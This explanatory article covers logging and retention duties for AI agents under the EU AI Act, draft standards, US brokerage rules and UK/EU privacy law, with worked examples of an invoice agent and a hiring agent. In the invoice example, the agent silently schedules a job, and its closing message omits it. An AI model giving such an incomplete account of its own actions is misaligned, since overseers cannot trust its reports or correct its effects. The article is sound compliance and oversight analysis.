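Scott Shambaugh's chances of identifying the agent's operator depended on what records GitHub and the blog's host happened to have kept. For some uses of AI, the law requires companies to keep logs. But privacy law often limits this logging, because a log detailed enough to explain what an agent did usually contains a lot of information about customers and employees.

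### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging rules cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk. Some are used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III, such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery (Annex I).

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must be good enough to identify situations in which the system may become a risk or has changed substantially, to monitor it once it is on the market, and to let the organisation using it check how it is working.

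Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out a face in a crowd. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For any other high-risk agent, the builder has to work out which events are relevant. The article does not mention tool calls, approvals or database changes. A bare list of shell commands would record "events" but would hardly serve the article's three purposes, so the builder probably has to log more than the wording requires.

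According to the text of Article 19 on activeMind.legal, the provider has a separate duty to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26(6), also on activeMind.legal, puts the same duty on the deployer. Both duties cover only logs under that party's control, and apply unless other law, "in particular" data protection law, sets a different rule.

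Under the Act, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and sells it or puts it into service under their own name. Putting a system into service includes using it oneself, so a company that builds an agent for its own staff can be both provider and deployer.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, as National Law Review reports, and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

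### An invoice agent and a hiring agent

The agent in the invoice case is probably not high-risk, since correcting totals is not among the listed uses. That could change if the company also used it to rate customers' creditworthiness from their late payments. If the agent is not high-risk, Articles 12, 19 and 26 would not require the company to log its actions, even after December 2027.

An agent that screens job applicants is different, because employment is on the list. Suppose an employer buys such an agent from a software firm. The agent reads 400 applications, shortlists 50 people and drafts 350 rejections, which a recruiter confirms. From December 2027, the software firm would have to build logging into the agent, and each company would have to keep the logs it controls. If the agent runs on the software firm's servers, the employer may control very little beyond the shortlist. The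 employer would be wise to secure access to the session logs in the contract, because the Act's duty to keep logs does not by itself give the employer a copy.

Besides keeping logs, an employer would have to provide competent human oversight and notify affected workers, their representatives, and people subject to AI-assisted decisions, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

Six months can be short for this purpose. An applicant rejected on 10 January 2028 might learn in August that the agent had been marking down everyone with a career break. If the employer had chosen the minimum period, it could have deleted the log on 10 July. The applicant could argue that a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of a hiring system must be long enough to cover complaints like this one. That seems right, but the article doesn't specify a longer period.

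Articles 12, 19 and 26(6) also do not settle whether the logging duties cover the later actions of scripts that an agent writes. Suppose an agent writes a program that scores new job applications every night, and three weeks later the program rejects someone. The call that created the program is clearly an event in the AI system's operation. The rejection comes from ordinary software, so an employer could argue that Article 12 does not cover it. It would be more sensible to treat the program as part of the system, since the agent built it to do the task that makes the system high-risk.

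Even a full technical log might miss what the recruiter did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors is not enough for high-risk work that people and AI do together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody really exercised. In the hiring example, the log might contain 350 confirmations. If the recruiter clicked through them all in four minutes, the log would show this weak oversight only if it recorded the time of each click and some sign of whether the recruiter opened the application. The paper's practical case for recording such details is much stronger than its legal claim that logs without them fail Article 12, which goes further than the wording clearly supports.

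### The unfinished logging standards

Article 12 has so little detail that a lot depends on technical standards. The international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*, it provides common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events in AI systems, for use alongside a risk management system.

Voting on an earlier draft of the AI system logging standard closed on 11 February 2026, according to a page from Serbia's standards institute (ISS, *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging*). Smith (2026) reported in *Two standards, one architecture* that by June the text had become a final draft, the last stage before publication. Its European counterpart, prEN 18229-1, was less advanced, and its draft (CEN-CENELEC, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) went out for comment in May. Smith noted in June that neither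 standard had been finalised.

The European draft matters more for companies covered by the Act, because it is meant to become a harmonised standard. A company that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The German engineering association VDE reports that the draft sets requirements for choosing which events to log based on risk, for the events deployers need for monitoring, and for what the instructions must tell deployers. The draft refers to the ISO/IEC standard for guidance on the details.

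Choosing which events to log by their risk is reasonable for a system with a fixed job, but harder for an agent that can write its own programs, because someone has to foresee a risky event before the log can include it. A team assessing the invoice agent could easily list "changes an invoice" and miss "schedules a job that sends email".

### Older duties: US securities firms

Some industries had strict record-keeping rules long before AI agents existed. For example, the main rule for US brokerage firms, eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to keep certain core records for at least six years. They must keep communications about their business, and any approvals of those communications, for at least three years.

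A firm that stores these records electronically must either use a format that nobody can rewrite or erase, or keep a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every change and deletion. The firm must be able to recreate the original record from the audit trail. A hash chain alone would not be enough, because it cannot restore an altered record.

The rule depends on what the firm sent or did, whatever technology it used. If the company in the invoice case were a brokerage and the reminders concerned its customers' accounts, it would have to keep all 300 emails for three years, even though an ordinary scheduled program sent them. The AI Act takes nearly the opposite approach, starting from the system's own events, and may miss effects that arise later.

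The brokerage rule does less to preserve evidence of how an email came about. The call that registered the nightly job does not clearly fit any category on the rule's list, such as communications or account records. The developer's instruction to the agent might count as an internal communication, but the rule was written for messages between people.

FINRA, the industry body that oversees these firms, has so far dealt with this through suggestions. Its *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that agents may act beyond the user's authority and that multi-step reasoning can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain". It suggests that firms using generative AI might store logs of prompts and outputs and record which model version they used and when. For agents, it suggests firms consider how to track actions and decisions and where to involve a person.

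On January 27, 2026, FINRA published a description of the AI agents its members were beginning to explore (Orrick, *FINRA publishes agentic AI overview within financial services*, 2026). Ruppert, in *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, lists six kinds, including agents that execute trades, write software or look for market manipulation, and says the description creates no new legal requirements.

PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) reports that a panel of securities lawyers, compliance executives and technology providers agreed in the summer that neither FINRA nor the SEC, the federal securities regulator, had yet set retention rules specific to AI. The panel, which the technology firm Red Oak organised, also agreed that existing duties generally apply whether a person or an AI did the work. A brokerage therefore has to keep records of an AI agent's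 trades and emails. It is much less certain whether it also has to keep the session that led to them, though a cautious firm would.

### Why a good log is a privacy problem

A harness that stores everything the agent reads will collect information that nobody set out to record. In the invoice case, a full session log could contain:

- the names, addresses and debts of customers, because the agent ran a query to look at the wrong invoices
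- the database password, because the agent opened a settings file that contained it
- a private conversation about a colleague's illness, because the agent searched the messaging service for the policy on reminders
- every instruction the developer wrote, and how many seconds they took to approve each command

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, EU data protection law continues to apply to personal data processed under the Act (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The main data protection law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the UK has its own version.

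The UK's data protection authority, the ICO, published its early thinking on agents in January 2026. Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection* notes that the report is explicitly not guidance. The report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* states that an organisation cannot pass its duties to an agent or blame the agent for errors. The organisation remains responsible even though it does not fully control the agent's behaviour, because it chose to deploy the agent and decided how much risk to tolerate.

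Three principles in that chapter apply directly to logs. Purpose limitation requires an organisation to have a clear purpose for collecting personal information and to use the information in ways people would reasonably expect. Data minimisation requires the information to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for that purpose. Under storage limitation, the organisation must keep the information no longer than the purpose requires.

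The ICO adds that organisations should not give agents access to information "just because it might be useful in the future". It is discussing what an agent may read, but the same reasoning could count against logs, which companies keep because they might be useful. The best answer is that finding out what went wrong is a real purpose from the moment the agent starts work. That purpose justifies keeping the command that changed 1,200 invoices, but it is a poor reason to keep the conversation about the colleague's illness, which the agent retrieved by accident.

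Purpose limitation also restricts how a company may use a log. The invoice log records approval times so that an auditor can check whether a person approved a change. If a manager used those times to rank developers by speed, the developers could fairly object that they were not collected for that purpose. People who expect the log to be used against them may also approve changes more slowly to appear careful, or do the work outside the harness.

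The ICO regards the ability to trace how an agent used personal information as part of accountability, and expects good practice to include "observability techniques" alongside privacy protections such as masking and limited permissions. A company that kept no log could not tell a customer where their information had gone. But the ICO doubts that organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents effectively, and suggests that they may have to rely on other agents to supervise them. The supervising agents would read the same personal information again and produce their own logs.

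People also have rights to see, correct and erase information about them, which can conflict with keeping a log that nobody can alter. Suppose an agent wrongly noted that a customer was bankrupt. Changing the old entry would make the log false, because the agent did write that. It would be better to add a correction as a new entry and link the two. If the company had to erase the customer's details altogether, removing them from a hash-chained log would break the chain. The company can avoid this by chaining only hashes from the start and storing the text elsewhere, so that it can delete the text without breaking the chain.

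### What a 30-day limit does to a slow effect

Short retention periods protect privacy, and some are already standard. Manji's Claude Code transcripts lasted only about 30 days. OpenAI stores no data for some customers, so they cannot get a copy of a session from OpenAI if they did not save it themselves.

Suppose the only full record of the invoice session is a transcript with a 30-day limit:

| Day | What happens |
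|---|---|
| 0 | The agent registers the nightly job |
| 14 | The job sends the first reminders |
| 17 | A customer pays a second time, which leads to the overdraft fee |
| 30 | The software deletes the transcript |
| 38 | The customer reads a bank statement and complains |

On day 38, the company can still find the job in the scheduler, its script on the server, the old and new totals in the database log, and perhaps the email firm's record of the reminders. It can therefore establish what sent the emails. It has lost the developer's request, the old billing guide as the agent read it, any record of whether the job was approved, and the closing message that left out the job. It also cannot restore the conversation and re-run the agent without the guide to test why the agent registered the job, so the developer and the company are left with competing recollections.

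More generally, if an effect appears d days after the session, someone notices it k days later, and the company keeps the log for R days, the log survives to the inquiry only if

d + k ≤ R

Here d is 14 and k is 24, so the records must be kept for at least 38 days for the inquiry to use them. If the customer had complained the day after the email, 30 days would have been enough. The AI Act's six months would also have been enough in this case, but not for a job that runs once a year. Any retention period counted from the end of the session will be too short for a job with a long enough delay.

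A better rule would have the company keep the record of how a job was created for as long as the job exists, plus a fixed period for complaints. For the nightly job, that record is small. It consists of the request, the tool call, the script, the approval and the parts of the guide that the agent read. The company could delete the rest of the session after 30 days.

### Ways to keep less, and what each one loses

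Companies can also reduce what a log reveals while they have it. Four methods are common suggestions, and each gives up something different:

| Method | What the company keeps | Evidence it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes in place of content | Proof that a given text is or is not the original | What the text was, unless a copy survives somewhere |
| Redaction | The steps, without names, passwords or other details | Whether the agent used the right person's details |
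| Tiered access | Everything, with few people able to read it | Nothing at first, but outsiders cannot check the restricted part themselves |
| Retention based on risk | Full records of risky sessions | Most of the evidence about sessions that wrongly seemed safe |

Hashes work well for long texts such as scripts, but badly for short values, which anyone can guess. There are only a million possible amounts from £0.01 to £10,000, and an ordinary computer can hash them all in about a second and find the match. A keyed hash prevents outsiders from doing this, but anyone who holds the key still can.

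Redaction suits passwords best, since an investigator almost never needs them. The log can record which credential the agent used and leave out its value. Names are harder to redact, because if the software replaces every name with "[customer]", nobody can tell whether the agent emailed one customer 300 times or 300 customers once. Giving each customer a consistent code, such as "customer 17", keeps that distinction, and a separate, restricted list can link codes to names. Account numbers need consistent codes too, because the check for new payees that Kekatos and colleagues tested is impossible if every account number is replaced with the same placeholder.

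Automatic redaction can also miss a password written in an unusual form, or remove part of a message that contained an attacker's instruction. A company might therefore keep the original for a few days under tight restrictions, then delete it if nothing has gone wrong.

Tiered access appeals to investigators because it keeps the most evidence. In the invoice case, the developer's manager might see only that a session took place and which systems it changed. An incident team could open the tool calls, and reading the customers' details might need approval from two people. The company should also log who opens the records, or an employee could browse private messages unnoticed. However, because all the information is kept, a thief who gets past the restrictions gets everything, and restricting access does not satisfy storage limitation once the company no longer needs the data.

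Retention based on risk is a workable compromise only if the company can recognise the risk at the time. A company that kept only sessions with an irreversible tool call would have discarded the invoice session, because registering a job is reversible. A better test is whether the session left behind something that can act later, such as a scheduled job, a new permission, a forwarding rule or a changed instruction file. The harness can detect many of these from the tool call alone, without reading any customer's data. It would still miss a job that a script created without recording it in its output, so comparing the scheduler before and after the session is worth the small extra effort.
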